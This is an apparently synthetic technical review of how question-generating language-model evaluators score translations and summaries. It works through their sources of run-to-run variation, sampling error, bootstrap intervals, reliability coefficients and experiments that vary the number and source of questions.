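# Stability and sensitivity of language-model evaluators that generate their own questions

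## How an evaluator that writes its own questions works

A question-generating evaluator is a program that grades a text with a reading test. A language model writes questions about what the text should convey, a language model answers them using only that text, and the program turns the answers into a score. Researchers use these evaluators on machine translations, summaries and long AI-written reports, where hiring people to read every output would be slow and expensive.

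Language models choose their words partly by chance, so running the evaluator twice on the same text may produce different questions, answers and scores. If one translation system scores 54% and another scores 56%, the gap means little unless a second run would reproduce it. The score also has to change when the meaning of the text changes, since an evaluator that gave every text 50% would be perfectly stable but uninformative.

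### Why score a text by questions

Older automatic metrics compare words. BLEU, the usual metric for translation, counts how many short word sequences in a machine's translation also occur in a human translation of the same text, called the reference. ROUGE does something similar for summaries. Both take little compute, but they give every word about the same weight. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) illustrates the problem by comparing "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" with the same sentence with "not" added. The two share nearly all their words and word pairs but have opposite meanings.

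Word overlap can also reward a system for guessing words that are typical of the target language. Ranum, Fish and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond BLEU*, studied six systems that translate sign language videos into written German or Chinese. On average, 37% of the BLEU score came from function words such as prepositions and particles, many of which have no counterpart in signing. When the researchers replaced the visual signal with noise, the systems still produced 69% to 78% as many of the reference's function words as before, but only 7% to 16% as many of its content words.

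Asking a language model for an overall grade avoids word counting, but the grades can be too generous to be useful. In *SurveyBench*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a model grade surveys of academic fields written by four AI systems from 1 to 5, without a human survey for comparison. The systems averaged between 4.97 and 5.00 for content, and human-written surveys averaged 4.94. The researchers then asked detailed questions drawn from human-written surveys, and the same systems scored between 1.48 and 3.19 on a scale where the human survey counts as 10. These questions favour human surveys, so the drop exaggerates the difference in quality, but they did separate the systems from one another.

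A score of 60% from such an evaluator means that the text supports the right answer to 60% of the questions. The score reflects only the content that the questions cover, so fluency and readability need separate measures.

### Temperature and greedy decoding

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a number, $y_i$, and the program converts these numbers into probabilities. The documentation of the AI developer Mistral gives the usual formula:

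$$P(i) = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{y_k/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks a token other than the most probable one. Suppose the model has only two tokens to choose from, with numbers 2 and 1. It picks the token with the lower number 27% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 19% of the time at 0.7. In greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable token. Most services treat a temperature of zero as a request for greedy decoding, according to the hosting company Together AI, which recommends it for tasks with a single correct answer.

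Some models no longer let users set the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting. Anyone who builds an evaluator on that model therefore can't lower the temperature to make its output less random.

### Building the question bank

Ranum and colleagues designed their pipeline to evaluate sign language translation. It generates questions from the reference translation and checks whether the machine translation, called the candidate, contains the answers. It does not use the video. In the sign language experiments, one freely downloadable model, Qwen2.5-32B, performs every step, using greedy decoding in all but two places.

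The model first uses greedy decoding to copy "content units" out of the reference. Each unit is a span of words that names one checkable thing. The prompt asks for nine kinds: entities, actions, attributes, quantities, times, locations, relations, negations and polarity (whether a statement affirms or denies). If this step returns nothing, the program tries again at a temperature of 0.7.

The model then writes two to four multiple-choice questions for each content unit, over two passes. One pass uses greedy decoding, and the other samples at a temperature of 0.7 to pick up questions the greedy pass misses. The program merges the two sets and removes duplicates.

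Every question also needs four wrong options, called distractors. They must be plausible, different from one another, and in the same language and register as the right answer, without rewording it. The program shuffles the five options and adds a sixth, "not stated", always last. Someone guessing among the six would be right 17% of the time, but an answerer (the model that answers the questions) can choose "not stated" instead of guessing. A text with none of the relevant information should therefore score close to zero, which is the evaluator's floor, or lowest score.

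Three automatic checks, or gates, then reject faulty questions:

- The round-trip gate shows the answerer the reference itself. If the answerer cannot pick the right option even from there, it would be unfair to expect the answer from a candidate.
- The world-knowledge probe asks the question with no passage at all, and rejects it if the answerer still gets it right.
- The ambiguity gate asks which of the five content options the reference states or clearly implies, and rejects the question if there is more than one.

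The remaining questions and their correct answers form the question bank. For Phoenix-2014T, a test set of German weather forecasts, an average of 5,863 out of 10,030 questions remained, or about nine per reference. For CSL-Daily, a set of everyday Chinese phrases, the figures were 7,967 out of 12,373, or about seven per reference.

The same model writes the questions and runs the gates, so the gates could miss an error common to both roles. A human judge checked 200 finished questions and found the official answer correct in 99.5% of them, which suggests that such errors are rare. The judge also tried to answer the questions without the reference and succeeded 15% of the time, about the rate expected from blind guessing.

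### Answering and scoring

The answerer receives the candidate, one question and its six options. Its instructions are to rely only on the passage, to accept a paraphrase as a match, to choose "not stated" when the passage is silent, and to reply with a single digit. The score of a candidate $c$ is the fraction of questions it gets right:

$$q(c) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{j \in Q} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{answer}(j,c) = \text{key}(j)\right]$$

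Here $Q$ is the set of questions for that reference, $\text{key}(j)$ is the correct option for question $j$, and the bracketed term is 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise.

*Beyond BLEU* gives two descriptions of how to combine a translation system's sentence scores. An appendix describes an average of the scores, while the note to the main results describes the fraction of all questions, pooled across sentences, that were answered correctly. If a system gets nine of ten questions right on one sentence and neither of two on another, the average is 45% and the pooled figure is 75%. Results from two laboratories may therefore not be comparable unless both used the same method.

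We can apply the formula to an English sentence from the published examples: "The Tabaci River is a tributary of the River Leurda in Romania." Ranum and colleagues print eight questions that the pipeline wrote about this sentence but no candidate, so the two candidates here are invented. The first gets the country wrong: "The Tabaci River flows into the River Leurda in Hungary." The second swaps the rivers: "The River Leurda is a tributary of the Tabaci River in Romania." The table shortens the questions and gives the answers a careful reader would choose.

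| Question | Key | Wrong country | Rivers swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which river is a tributary of the Leurda? | Tabaci | Tabaci (right) | not stated (wrong) |
| Which country is the Tabaci in? | Romania | Hungary (wrong) | Romania (right) |
| What is the Tabaci? | tributary | tributary (right) | main river (wrong) |
| Of which river is the Tabaci a tributary? | Leurda | Leurda (right) | not stated (wrong) |
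| What is the Tabaci in relation to the Leurda? | tributary | tributary (right) | mainstream (wrong) |
| Which river is the Tabaci a tributary of? | Leurda | Leurda (right) | not stated (wrong) |
| Which country is the Leurda in? | Romania | Hungary (wrong) | Romania (right) |
| In which country is the Tabaci a tributary of the Leurda? | Romania | Hungary (wrong) | Romania or not stated |
| **Score** | | **5/8 = 62.5%** | **2/8 or 3/8** |

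The last question assumes that the Tabaci is the tributary. If the rivers are swapped, a strict answerer would choose "not stated" and a lenient one would choose "Romania", and this choice changes the score by 12.5 points.

The number of questions about a fact also determines how much that fact affects the score. Three of the eight questions are about the country, so a single wrong word lowers the score by 37.5 points. If the model had written only one question about the country, the same candidate would have scored five out of six, or 83%. Two of the questions are paraphrases of each other, and the duplicate filter kept both.

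The score does not reflect some differences between candidates. A candidate that left out the country would also get 62.5%, because a missing fact lowers the score as much as a false one. A candidate that repeated the reference and added that the Tabaci is the longest river in Europe would score 100%, because none of the questions is about the river's length.

### Where chance enters

The largest deliberate source of randomness is the question-writing pass, which samples at a temperature of 0.7. Ranum and colleagues don't send the server a random seed, a number that would make it repeat its random choices, so this pass almost never produces the same text twice. The extraction retry also samples at 0.7, but it affects only references for which the greedy attempt came back empty.

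The greedy steps can vary too. A server processes requests in batches, and the make-up of these batches keeps changing. This changes the order in which the hardware adds up long lists of rounded numbers, which slightly changes the totals. When two tokens are almost tied, that small difference can change which one the model picks, and this may change everything it writes afterwards. Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?*, saw their question sets change under greedy decoding for much the same reason. Longer outputs have more chances to change in this way, so extraction and distractor writing are more exposed than a one-digit answer.

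Small changes early in the pipeline affect later steps. A reworded question must pass the gates again and may fail one that the earlier wording passed. It also gets a new order of options, because the program computes the order from the text of the question and its answer. An unchanged question keeps its old order, so the shuffle itself adds no randomness.

Two practices can hide run-to-run variation, the spread of scores when the same evaluator scores the same material repeatedly. Ranum and colleagues' program stores every reply from the model and reuses it when a request is repeated, so a run that uses the stored replies gives exactly the same result. A fair measurement of the variation has to bypass that store. Laboratories also have good reason to reuse one question bank, since building a bank took 22 to 24 minutes on a single graphics card, while scoring another system against it took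 two or three. Repeated scoring with a saved bank shows only the variation in the answers. When the researchers regenerated everything ten times, the banks changed considerably, but the scores of whole systems hardly changed.

### Consistency, coverage and the form of the answers

Testing translations with comprehension questions is older than language models. *AskQE* (2025), which presents a question-based method for evaluating translations, cites 2011 work in which Berka and colleagues used yes/no questions to compare English–Czech translation systems by hand. Fernandes and colleagues write that most such efforts lapsed because people had to write the questions and check the answers.

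Automatic versions for summaries appeared in 2019. Eyal and colleagues made questions from a human-written reference summary, and a metric called SummaQA made them from the source document. Both blanked out names for a model to fill in. In 2020, QAGS, a metric by Wang and colleagues, used a model to write full questions from the summary being judged.

The text from which the questions are drawn determines what the score measures. Questions drawn from the judged text measure consistency, which is whether its claims agree with the source. *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the source reports that the Knicks beat the Rockets, but the summary says they beat the Bucks. The evaluator picks "the Bucks" from the summary, asks whom the Knicks beat, gets "the Rockets" from the source, and gives a low score. Questions drawn from the source measure coverage, which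 is how much of the source's content the judged text conveys. A single true sentence about a long report has perfect consistency but very poor coverage. Ranum and colleagues' pipeline measures coverage, with the reference in place of the source, which is why the invented claim about the longest river did not lower the score.

In *MQAG*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) used the same models to compare questions drawn from the summary with questions drawn from the source. On every dataset, scores from the summary-drawn questions agreed better with human grades. The human graders had mostly judged consistency, so one would expect this result if the two kinds of question measure different things. Fabbri and colleagues likewise warn that scores from source-drawn questions can conflate consistency with relevance.

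Evaluators also differ in the form of their answers. QAGS uses spans, which are phrases that the answerer copies from a text. It generates 100 questions per summary, filters them, keeps the 20 most probable, answers each from both the summary and the source, and measures how many words the two answers share. Wang and colleagues generated the questions with beam search, which follows several of the most probable wordings at once, because randomly sampled questions gave a noisy score unless there were many of them. On news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, QAGS had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgements, compared with 0.30 for the best word-overlap metric. On a second set, with much more condensed summaries, the correlations were only 0.17 for QAGS and 0.13 for the best word-overlap metric. Comparing spans also has some of the same problems as word-overlap metrics. For example, when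 asked where archaeologists had found mummified birds, the answerer took "six separate catacombs" from the article and "ancient Egypt" from the summary. Both were correct, but QAGS counted them as a mismatch.

*QAFactEval* replaced word matching with a trained model that judges whether two answers mean the same thing, though the choice of question writer mattered more than the choice of answerer. Manakul and colleagues avoided comparing phrases by using multiple-choice questions. Their answerer assigns a probability to each of four options, once after reading the source and once after reading the summary, and the score depends on the distance between the two sets of probabilities. If the answerer assigns 90% to one option and 10% to another after reading the source, then 60% and 40% to the same two after reading the summary, the distance is 0.3. The average distance over a sample of questions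 estimates the inconsistency between the two texts.

Recent evaluators often use free text. In *SurveyBench* a model answers in its own words from passages of the judged survey, or replies that it found no relevant content. A second model call grades the answer from 0 to 10, and the grade drops to zero if the cited passages do not support it. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongSumEval*, run both directions on summaries of long documents. For consistency they compare answers from the summary with answers from the document. For coverage they count the share of document questions that the summary can answer at all:

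$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{questions the summary can answer}}{\text{questions drawn from the document}}$$

This formula does not depend on whether the answer is right, so a summary with a false date gets full coverage credit for the date. Only the consistency score can reveal the error, and only if one of its questions is about the date. The prompt specifies just 6 to 12 questions per document, so each one changes the coverage score by 8 to 17 points.

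### Reliability, validity, sensitivity and invariance

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the things measured, so it depends on the texts as well as the evaluator. A one-point difference between runs hardly matters when the texts' scores range from 10% to 90%, but it can change the ranking when they all fall between 50% and 52%. Validity is whether the score measures what its makers say it does. A program that counted capital letters would be highly reliable but would not be a valid measure of translation quality.

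Ranum and colleagues also want a content metric to be sensitive and invariant. Sensitivity is how much the score changes when the meaning changes, for example when the two rivers are swapped. Invariance is how little the score changes when only the wording changes, for example when "is a tributary of" becomes "flows into".

An answerer told to accept paraphrases may also accept mistakes. Ranum and colleagues had a person answer 50 questions from real machine translations, and the person's answers matched the model's on 46. In each of the other four, the person chose "not stated" and the model chose a definite option, which earned credit in three cases. One disagreement was over a forecast of snow down to middle elevations, which the machine had translated as snow above about four hundred metres.

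## What sampling theory predicts about the scores

An evaluator asks only some of the questions it could have asked about a text, so its score is an estimate, much as an opinion poll is an estimate. Manakul and colleagues write this into the definition of MQAG, their multiple-choice metric for summaries. They define the inconsistency between a source $x$ and a summary $y$ as an average over all the questions a generator might ask:

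$$\mathcal{I}(x,y) = \int D\big(P_A(\mathbf{o}\mid q,x),\,P_A(\mathbf{o}\mid q,y)\big)\,P_G(q,\mathbf{o}\mid y)\,d\mathbf{o}\,dq$$

Here $P_G$ is the probability that the generator, having read the summary, writes question $q$ with answer options $\mathbf{o}$. $P_A$ stands for the probabilities that the answerer assigns to those options after reading one of the two texts, and $D$ is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. Nobody can list every possible question, so the program samples $N$ of them and takes a plain average:

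$$\mathcal{I}(x,y) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D\big(P_A(\mathbf{o}^{(i)}\mid q^{(i)},x),\,P_A(\mathbf{o}^{(i)}\mid q^{(i)},y)\big)$$

The MQAG score is one minus this figure. Ranum and colleagues use the fraction of questions answered correctly, which is the same kind of estimate. It estimates the fraction the answerer would get right if the generator kept writing questions forever.

More questions bring the estimate closer to the generator's average, but that average may itself be inaccurate. If the generator never produces questions about negation, adding more of its questions won't reveal a missing "not".

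### Four sources of variation

Suppose a laboratory scores a translation system on $n$ texts, with $m$ questions about each text, $k$ answers to each question and $l$ gradings of each answer. Chance affects which texts are in the test set, which questions the generator writes, how the answerer responds and how a grader marks the response. If the draws are independent, the variances (average squared distances from the mean) add up:

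$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{nm} + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{nmk} + \frac{\sigma_J^2}{nmkl}$$

The four numerators are the variances between texts, between questions about one text, between repeated answers to one question, and between repeated gradings of one answer. The table shows which of them a laboratory can average out, and how.

| Source of variation | More texts | More questions per text | More answers per question | More gradings per answer |
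|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of texts | shrinks | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Choice of questions | shrinks | shrinks | no effect | no effect |
| Answers | shrinks | shrinks | shrinks | no effect |
| Gradings | shrinks | shrinks | shrinks | shrinks |

Regenerating the bank several times and averaging the scores has the same effect as asking more questions per text. It reduces every term except the first.

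Some designs remove a term. In a multiple-choice evaluator the program compares a digit with the key, so the grading term is zero. MQAG also has no answer term, because it uses the answerer's probabilities instead of sampling an answer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using probabilities wherever the model can answer in a single token, but advises against lowering the temperature for the same purpose, because that can change the score being estimated. For example, if a model's chance of being right ranges evenly from one third to one across a set of true/false questions, its sampled answers are right 67% of the time on average. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more likely answer and is right on 75% of the questions.

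The formula has no term for the choice of models and prompts, which usually stays the same for the whole test. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how much such choices can matter by having three models judge 141 responses to prompts from a safety benchmark, AILuminate. Overall differences between the judges made up 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Their disagreements over particular responses made up another 16.7%, and the wording of the prompt less than 0.5%. A laboratory that uses one judge cannot measure the first two components, and adding more texts will not remove the largest. As the test set grows, the error bars shrink but the judge's error stays the same size, so they contain the right value less and less often. The choice of models that write and answer questions could have the same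 effect.

### One text and 641 texts

Take a single text on which the answerer would get 80% of all possible questions right. If the questions are independent, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the score and that 80%, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{m}}$$

With ten questions, the standard error is about 12.6 points. This text would score exactly 80% in only three runs out of ten, and 60% or less in about one run out of eight. Fifty questions reduce the standard error to 5.7 points. Reducing it to one point would take 1,600 questions, and few texts contain that many facts. Nguyen and colleagues' evaluator calls for 6 to 12 questions per document, so a summary's score could easily move by ten points between runs if each run used unrelated questions.

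Real questions are not independent, so scores can vary more or less than the formula predicts. Three questions about which country a river is in provide little more information than one, so ten such questions leave more uncertainty than the formula predicts. But a short sentence contains few facts, and a generator that avoids duplicates may ask about nearly all of them in every run. Two runs would then agree more closely than the formula predicts.

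Over a whole test set, much of the luck with questions cancels out. Phoenix-2014T, the set of German weather forecasts, has 641 usable texts with about nine questions each. If each text had the same 80% rate, the question term would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{641 \times 9}} \approx 0.005$$

or about 0.5 points. The same bank of questions can therefore be good enough to score a system and far too small to score one of its translations.

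Whether the choice of texts counts as error depends on what the laboratory wants to know. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving test with published questions, where a learner needs to know only those questions. Similarly, when someone grades one particular report, the text is fixed and only the questions, answers and gradings can vary. Someone choosing a translation system wants to know how it will do on sentences outside the test set, and for that purpose the text term usually matters most.

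### Resampling by text

Ranum and colleagues estimate this uncertainty with a bootstrap. Their program draws 641 texts at random from the 641 in the test set, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recomputes the score. It does this 2,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Each draw takes a text with all of its questions, because questions about one text tend to succeed or fail together. If a system mistranslates a whole sentence, all nine questions about it may fail. On CSL-Daily, the set of everyday Chinese phrases, 28% to 67% of sentences scored zero, depending on the system.

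The intraclass correlation describes how strong this tendency is:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between texts and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between results for the same text. When the correlation $\rho$ is zero, results for two questions about one text are no more alike than results for questions about different texts. When it is one, every question about a text has the same result, so nine questions give no more information than one. Treating the questions as independent underestimates the standard error by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$.

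The published figures for Fla-LLM, one of the six systems that Ranum and colleagues tested, allow a rough calculation. Using Fla-LLM's translations, the answerer got about 55% of 5,863 questions right. If the questions were independent, the standard error would be 0.65 points. The bootstrap by text gives an interval of 2.53 points either side, which corresponds to a standard error of 1.29 points, about twice as large. That implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.36. The choice of texts alone would produce a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the choice of questions alone about 0.5. These combine as squares, so they don't add up to 1.29. Fla-LLM's score varied by only 0.17 points when the researchers regenerated the question bank, as one might expect when most questions recur from one bank to the next.

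The size of the correction varies between tests. Miller computed standard errors with and without grouping for three other question sets. The grouped error was 3.05 times the ungrouped error on DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage, 1.10 times on RACE-H, which has three or four per passage, and 1.88 times on MGSM, which repeats each mathematics problem in ten languages. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends that researchers report the number of groups and the intraclass correlation so that readers can check whether an interval makes sense.

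The right group to resample is sometimes larger than one test item. Several people signed each phrase in CSL-Daily, so its 1,176 test items contain only 798 different sentences. Items with the same sentence have the same reference, and probably similar questions and difficulty. Ranum and colleagues resampled individual items, which may make their CSL-Daily intervals somewhat too narrow.

They also write that their intervals cover the choice of texts but not the regeneration of the bank. In theory the intervals cover part of both. A text that happens to get easy questions scores higher, which adds to the differences between texts that the bootstrap picks up. Adding a separate term for question luck that is independent across texts would count it twice. But the bootstrap misses any change that moves the scores of all the texts in a run together, such as an update to the model that writes the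 questions.

### Comparing two systems on one bank

When two systems answer to the same bank, they share some of its luck. A bank with unusually many easy questions raises both scores, and the difference between them changes less than either score does:

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B) = \operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)$$

The covariance, $\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)$, measures how far the two scores rise and fall together. If they have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, comparing the systems text by text halves the variance of the difference. Wang reports a larger gain for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable when the analysis ignores the pairing. Pairing the results by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers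 lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Ranum and colleagues report that five of their six systems "cannot be told apart" on Phoenix-2014T, because the intervals around the five scores all overlap. Overlapping intervals are a weak test when the systems translated the same sentences. The highest and lowest of the five, CiCo and C2RL, are 3.4 points apart. If their errors were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would be 3.4 ± 3.7 points, which includes zero. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would be 3.4 ± 2.6 points, which does not. The published tables do not give the correlation. A paired analysis might well separate some of the five systems, although with ten pairs to compare, one apparent difference could arise by chance.

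Errors that systems share can also help keep a ranking stable. SignCL and GFSLT, the closest pair, were 0.35 points apart on average and finished in the same order in all ten reruns. This is weak evidence of shared errors, because two systems with independent errors would do the same about 29% of the time, given how much each score varied.

### Reliability coefficients

Reliability coefficients measure error relative to the total variation in scores. The intraclass correlation is a reliability coefficient for systems if systems replace texts in its formula. It then equals the variance between systems divided by the sum of that variance and the variance between repeated scores of the same system.

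The generalizability coefficient extends this to several sources of error at once. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applies it to tests in which language models grade the answers of other AI systems:

$$G = \frac{V_{\text{system}}}{V_{\text{system}}+V_{\text{error}}}, \qquad V_{\text{error}} = \frac{V_{\text{item}}}{I}+\frac{V_{\text{judge}}}{J}+\frac{V_{\text{both}}}{IJ}+\frac{V_{\text{repeat}}}{IJK}$$

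$V_{\text{system}}$ is the variance between systems, and $I$, $J$ and $K$ are the numbers of test items, judges and repeats. The error $V_{\text{error}}$ includes only variation that can change the order of the systems, so it excludes item difficulty that affects all systems equally. Its terms cover items that suit one system ($V_{\text{item}}$), judges that favour one system ($V_{\text{judge}}$), judges that favour a system on particular items ($V_{\text{both}}$), and variation between repeats ($V_{\text{repeat}}$).

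The judge term is not divided by the number of items, so with one judge the coefficient cannot exceed $V_{\text{system}}/(V_{\text{system}}+V_{\text{judge}})$, however many items are added. For MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, Anand put this ceiling at 0.60 with a pool of nine judges, one of them deliberately weak, and at 0.80 with six current models. For an evaluator with a multiple-choice answer key, the answerer would take the judge's place in the formula. If the answerer favors one system's style over another's, adding texts and questions won't correct the ranking.

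McDonald's omega is a coefficient for a total made up of several measurements that may differ in quality. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, asked each judge model to pick the best of five responses 100 times, and treated each repeat as one measurement:

$$\omega = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2+\sum_i\theta_{ii}+2\sum_{i<j}\theta_{ij}}$$

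The loading $\lambda_i$ is how strongly repeat $i$ reflects the underlying judgement, $\theta_{ii}$ is its error variance, and $\theta_{ij}$ is the covariance between the errors of repeats $i$ and $j$. Omega assumes that all the repeats measure one thing. If a judge makes the same mistake every time, the mistake becomes part of the estimated underlying judgement and raises the coefficient.

Omega also describes the combined result of all the repeats, which can be far more reliable than any one of them. If half the variance in a single judgement is error, the reliability of one judgement is 0.5, but omega for 100 of them is 0.99. A laboratory that runs its evaluator once should not quote the 0.99. In a preliminary test, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty found that the agreement between three judges ranged from 0.167 to 1.00 across 100 repeats, with half the repeats falling between 0.395 and 0.469.

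All these coefficients rise when the things being compared are further apart, even if the evaluator is no better. On Phoenix-2014T, for example, five of the systems scored between 53% and 56.5%, and the sixth, SingleStream, scored 66%. If the errors from the choice of texts again have a correlation of 0.5 between systems, the generalizability coefficient for all six is about 0.96. Without SingleStream it is about 0.5, even though the evaluator, the texts and the questions are the same.

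Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated a judge that marked 4.72% of checklist items wrongly, and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20, a common coefficient for items marked right or wrong, went from 0.01 to 0.68. On 180 real judgements, KR-20 was 0.5223 for the model's marks and 0.5231 for error-free marks. Zhu recommends also computing a coefficient on error-free marks, since a low value there shows that the material is the cause.

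The standard error of measurement avoids much of this problem by expressing the error in points:

$$\text{SEM} = \sigma_X\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

$\sigma_X$ is the standard deviation of the observed scores, and $\rho$ is their reliability. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives an example in which scores with a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90 have a standard error of measurement of 1.58 points. A difference between two systems would have to be about 4.4 points before it was unlikely to be chance. In the Phoenix-2014T example, the standard error of measurement is about 0.92 points with or without SingleStream, although the coefficient falls by almost half.

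An error in points is also easier to estimate. A laboratory may have thousands of judgements for estimating the error, but only a few systems for estimating how much systems differ. In Anand's data, the uncertainty was about 7% either way for the smallest detectable difference and over 100% for the variance between systems.

### How many repeats

One run cannot show its own variation, and a few runs show it poorly. Suppose an evaluator scores a system $R$ times and the scores have a standard deviation of $s$. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation $\sigma$ is

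$$s\sqrt{\frac{R-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}} \;\le\; \sigma \;\le\; s\sqrt{\frac{R-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}$$

where the $\chi^2$ values are percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with $R-1$ degrees of freedom.

| Runs | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 × the estimate | 6.3 × the estimate |
| 5 | 0.60 × | 2.9 × |
| 10 | 0.69 × | 1.8 × |
| 30 | 0.80 × | 1.3 × |

If three runs have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the true standard deviation could be from 0.16 to 1.9 points. A laboratory that assumes the true figure is 0.3 might treat a one-point difference between systems as real when run-to-run variation could easily produce it. Ten runs with the same standard deviation would narrow the range to 0.21 to 0.55 points.

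Comparing scores text by text gives a better estimate from the same runs. Two runs over 641 texts give 641 pairs of scores, and each pair gives a rough estimate of how much that text's score varies. If all the texts' scores varied equally, averaging these estimates would give the spread to within about 6%. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems and, for this reason, conclude in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* that two or three runs are enough to separate variation between runs from variation between problems. The method assumes that each text's score varies independently. If something shifts all the scores in a run together, only repeating the whole test will show how large the shift is.

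Repeats are less useful for making a score more precise. Miller calculates that if the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, answering each question twice reduces the variance by a third, and unlimited repeats reduce it by two thirds. Zhou and colleagues found a much smaller benefit, because the models got the same result on all five attempts for about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's interval by 14%, and no model's by more than 23%. When repeats help this little, money is better spent on new problems or texts.

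How stable a score appears also depends on what it is compared with. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) tests a tool that scores the safety of AI models from 0 to 100. For safe models, a single run was typically 8.3 points from the average of ten runs, while an average of nine runs was only 0.9 points away. The paper concludes that ten runs make the score stable to within about a point. But if the nine runs are among the ten, the two averages must be close. Sampling nine of the ten runs without replacement would make the typical distance nine times smaller than for a single run, almost exactly as the paper reports. The average of ten independent runs would typically be nearly 3 points from the long-run average, which is a large error for a tool meant to detect differences as small as 5 points.

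The model must also generate a new response for each repeat. When Anand first repeated each judgement, 99.8% of the repeated responses were identical, character for character, because the service that passed requests to the models was returning stored replies. The measured variation between runs was zero, and the problem was visible only in the identification numbers on the responses.

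## Experiments that vary the questions

A direct way to test how much an evaluator depends on its questions is to change only the questions. Researchers have varied the number of questions and the model that writes them, and in one study people wrote the questions instead. Most of these experiments compare how well the scores agree with human ratings, not the scores themselves. The usual measure of agreement is a correlation, which is 1 when scores and ratings rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they are unrelated.

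### The number of questions

Wang and colleagues tested QAGS, their consistency metric for summaries, with 5 to 50 questions per summary. They had human ratings for 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and for 239 from XSum, a set of one-sentence news summaries.

| Questions per summary | Correlation, CNN/Daily Mail | Correlation, XSum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
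| 20 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.58 | 0.18 |

On CNN/Daily Mail, increasing the number of questions from 5 to 10 made no difference, but increasing it from 10 to 20 raised the correlation by 0.13. Part of that increase may be due to chance, because the paper gives one result per setting, and with 235 summaries a correlation of 0.55 has a 95% interval of about 0.45 to 0.63. On XSum, the number of questions hardly affected the correlation, which suggests that something other than too few questions kept it low.

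Manakul and colleagues varied the number of questions in MQAG, their multiple-choice metric, from 1 to 50. They plotted the average correlation and its standard deviation, which they estimated by resampling. As they added questions, the average rose smoothly and the standard deviation shrank. The correlation was still rising slightly at 50 questions, but they stopped there because each question took about three seconds on an older graphics card.

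Their other results can be used to compare 20 questions with 50, apparently with the same models and settings. The correlation rises from 0.23 to 0.31 on XSum, but stays at about 0.93 on SummEval, another set of news summaries, and at about 0.77 on a set of podcast summaries. This is probably because the XSum figure compares scores of single summaries, while the other two compare summarization systems, whose scores are averaged over at least 100 documents, which cancels out most of the random variation from the questions.

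*Cross-Examination Framework* (2026), which presents an evaluator for translations and other rewritten texts, directly measures how much the scores vary. It reports ten runs each with 3, 5, 10 and 20 questions per document on translations from English into Japanese. With three questions, the variance of the consistency score reached 46 for human translations and 145 for translations by a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. If the scores run from 0 to 100, these variances correspond to standard deviations of about 7 and 12 points. The worse translations probably had less stable scores because a perfect translation passes any set of questions, while the score of a partly correct one depends on which parts the questions cover. The paper uses ten questions as a compromise between stability and cost.

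Fewer questions may be enough to pick a winner. In *SESSE* (2026), a model chooses the better of two responses by answering sub-questions about them. Accuracy levelled off after the first few sub-questions from each cluster in the question bank. For Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the three models that wrote their own banks, adding more sub-questions slightly reduced accuracy, which the paper attributes to a lack of variety in its questions. But the winner can stay the same while the margin changes considerably, so a laboratory that needs a precise score can't assume that a few questions are enough.

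### The model that writes the questions

Wang and colleagues also tested three question writers of different quality, measured by perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at predicting real questions. As perplexity rose from 5.5 to 9.5 to 18.6, the correlation on CNN/Daily Mail fell from 0.55 to 0.50 to 0.48. On XSum there was no clear trend, with correlations of 0.17, 0.20 and 0.16. Better answerers did not raise the correlation either. On CNN/Daily Mail, it was 0.51 with the answerer that did best on a standard reading test and 0.55 with the one that did worst. Wang and colleagues concluded that QAGS is robust to the quality of both models.

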